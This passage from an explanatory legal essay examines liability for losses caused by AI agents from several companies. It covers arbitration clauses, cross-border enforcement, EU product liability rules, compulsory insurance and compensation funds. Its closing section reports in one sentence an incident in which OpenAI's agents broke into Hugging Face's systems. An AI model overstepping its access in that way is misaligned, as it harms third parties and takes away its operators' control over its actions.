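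Class actions exist for this situation, but companies often exclude them by contract. Anthropic's business customers give up class actions and take disputes to a single arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, also ban class actions but let customers take individual claims to a small claims court. Under those terms, if 25 or more customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, an arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50.

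These clauses don't bind people who never accepted them, such as the shops in this example. But the shops would have difficulty showing that their losses came from the same fault, because the evidence would be in the agent provider's records.

Regulators and consumer groups can act for many people at once. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let approved organisations seek compensation on behalf of consumers. The directive doesn't cover small businesses, although their claims may be worth just as little and be just as hard to prove.

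### When the company is abroad

An American judgment is worth little against a carrier whose money is in a country that won't enforce it. Under the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, the EU, the UK and several other countries enforce each other's civil judgments. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

Arbitration works better across borders, because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention of 1958. But the companies must have agreed to arbitrate, and the clinic has no agreement with the carrier. A shared framework could solve this by having every member accept arbitration of claims from any other member.

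European law also gives consumers someone in the EU to sue if a defective product's manufacturer is based elsewhere. The Product Liability Directive makes the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable as well as the manufacturer. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. These rules work well for physical goods, but if a consumer downloads an agent from a foreign website, there may be no such company in the EU.

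### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Governments could require deployers to have insurance, as they do with drivers. The European Parliament proposed this in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed two years later. Compulsory insurance would reduce the judgment-proof problem, because a company with few assets would have to pay a premium that reflected the harm it could do.

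The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may not be willing to sell it. If they exclude AI or can't estimate the risk, companies that can't find cover are in effect banned from using agents. The requirement also lets insurers decide who may use agents. If insurers charge every company the same price because they can't tell careful companies from careless ones, the requirement gives no company a reason to take more care.

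Cost is a weaker objection, at least for freight. If a carrier that makes 300 trips a year paid $1,500 for cover, the cover would add $5 to the price of each trip.

The scope of the requirement matters more. American trucking companies generally need at least $750,000 of insurance for injuries and damage to the public, but most don't have to insure the freight itself. A similar rule for agents could leave the clinic's loss uncovered.

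A compensation fund can help when nobody has insurance or the victim can't find the party at fault. In the UK, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. The Product Liability Directive expressly allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

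A levy of one cent on each of a billion handoffs would raise $10 million, enough for 100 losses the size of the clinic's. But nobody can count handoffs between companies. Collecting the levy from model developers would be easier, because there are few of them and they already measure their customers' usage. The developers would then pay for many of the deployers' mistakes, such as leaving out an alarm, and would presumably pass the cost on to careful and careless customers alike.

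The usual objection to a fund is that careful companies subsidise careless ones. The fund can reduce this subsidy by charging more to companies with a history of claims and by suing the party at fault after paying the victim. The case for a fund is therefore strongest when it pays only victims who can't identify a liable party or collect from one. If it paid for every failure, companies would have less reason to keep the records that identify the party at fault.

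### The disputes so far

The best-known disputes over AI agents have each concerned one company's software. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, and no other company's agent was involved. Workday's case involves a vendor and many employers, but the job applicants challenge Workday's own recommendation system. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity is about whether Perplexity's shopping agent may use Amazon's website.

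Axios describes about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. It also describes claims that health insurers used AI to deny care improperly. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of these matters has produced a judgment or settlement that divides a loss among organisations whose agents shared a task.

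Companies may have settled disputes over agents' mistakes privately. Arbitration is usually confidential, so if two of a developer's customers had arbitrated a dispute over whose agent misread an order, other companies would probably never learn how the arbitrator divided the loss.
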